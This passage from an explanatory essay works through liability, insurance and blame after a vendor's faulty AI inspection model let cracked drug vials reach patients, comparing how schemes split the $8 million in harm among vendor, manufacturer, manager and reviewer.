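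**A named signer.** If the reviewer signs for every vial, the reviewer answers for all 160, including the 80 that more time would have caught. This is the kind of misplaced blame Elish describes. If the production manager signs for the threshold and the review time instead, the manager answers for two decisions they could have changed. Correcting both would have cut the number sold from 160 to 40, even with the vendor's faulty model.

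Under **strict liability**, the manufacturer owes the patients the full $8 million, although the vendor hid the weakness. Even on the advertised figures, with a miss rate of 2% rising to 5%, the manufacturer's two decisions would have raised the number of cracked vials sold from 8 to 40, causing $1.6 million of extra harm to save $93,000. A manufacturer that expected to pay for that harm would have left both settings alone.

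However, a patient with an infection may never learn that the vial was cracked. The cuts still look profitable to a manufacturer that expects to pay for less than about 6% of the harm.

A court could divide liability according to how many cracked vials each company could have kept off the market. The vendor's fix would have stopped 120, the old threshold 80, and a slower review 80. These add up to 280, although the factory sold only 160, because more than one change would have stopped some of the same vials. If the court divided the $8 million in proportion, the vendor would pay 120/280, or about $3.4 million. But if it counted the manufacturer's two decisions as one, each company would pay $4 million, because correcting both decisions would have stopped 120 vials, the same number as the vendor's fix.

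Neither calculation is obviously right, and the companies could spend much of the difference arguing over which one to use. The rule would need to specify the method in advance. It should also let patients collect full compensation from either company, so that they don't have to wait for the dispute to end or lose money if the vendor goes bankrupt.

**Insurance or a fund** would pay patients even if both companies were bankrupt, provided that someone connects their injuries to the vials. The effect on the manufacturer depends on how its contribution is set. If 100 similar manufacturers each pay an equal share, the $6 million of harm from this manufacturer's two decisions raises its contribution by only $60,000. Those decisions saved it $93,000, so it still gains $33,000. An insurer could prevent this by putting vials it knows are cracked through the manufacturer's system and charging more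 if the system misses too many.

None of the four schemes has much effect on the regulator. Suppose a full inspection halfway through the year would have had a 30% chance of finding the threshold change and getting it reversed. On average, the inspection would have kept 12 cracked vials off the market, a benefit of $600,000, which is probably far more than a few extra days of inspection cost. Since patients can seldom sue a regulator over how it uses its staff, accountability would mostly have to come from lawmakers and published results.

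These facts would change who should answer for the failure:

| If it turned out that | Then |
|---|---|
| The vendor had disclosed the weakness | Most of the vendor's share would move to the manufacturer |
| The vendor had recommended the new threshold | The vendor's share would rise |
| The reviewer had asked for more time and the manager refused | The manager would deserve more blame |
| The reviewer had ten seconds but approved images without looking | The reviewer would deserve blame, but the manufacturer would still owe the patients |
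| The manufacturer had few assets | Patients would depend on insurance or the vendor |

### Compensation, prevention and blame

No single scheme does well at compensating victims, preventing another failure and assigning blame, but one scheme doesn't have to do all three. For compensation, strict liability backed by compulsory insurance seems best, because patients would have one company to claim from and the insurance would provide the money to pay them.

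Prevention depends on the people who can fix the problem cheaply. The manufacturer controls the threshold and the review time, and strict liability already gives it a reason to be careful if enough victims are traced. But only the vendor knew about the weakness, so the manufacturer should be able to recover part of the loss from a vendor that hid such a weakness, regardless of any limit in the contract. This might drive some small vendors out of business unless they carry insurance too.

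Blame should depend on what each person knew and could have done. The vendor's staff who hid the test results deserve the most. The manager deserves some for raising the threshold without first testing the model on known cracks. The reviewer, who had three seconds per image and no say in the matter, deserves little or none.

Assigning blame can get in the way of prevention, because frightened employees may hide their mistakes. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks decided not to single out individuals, and one of its chairs later said that singling them out would have torn the commission apart. Thompson thinks this decision made the report less useful as a guide for the future, since it's hard to learn from decisions without examining who made them. The vial factory could promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, but still discipline anyone who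 conceals one. Under such a policy, the reviewer might have felt safe telling the manager early in the year that three seconds wasn't enough.
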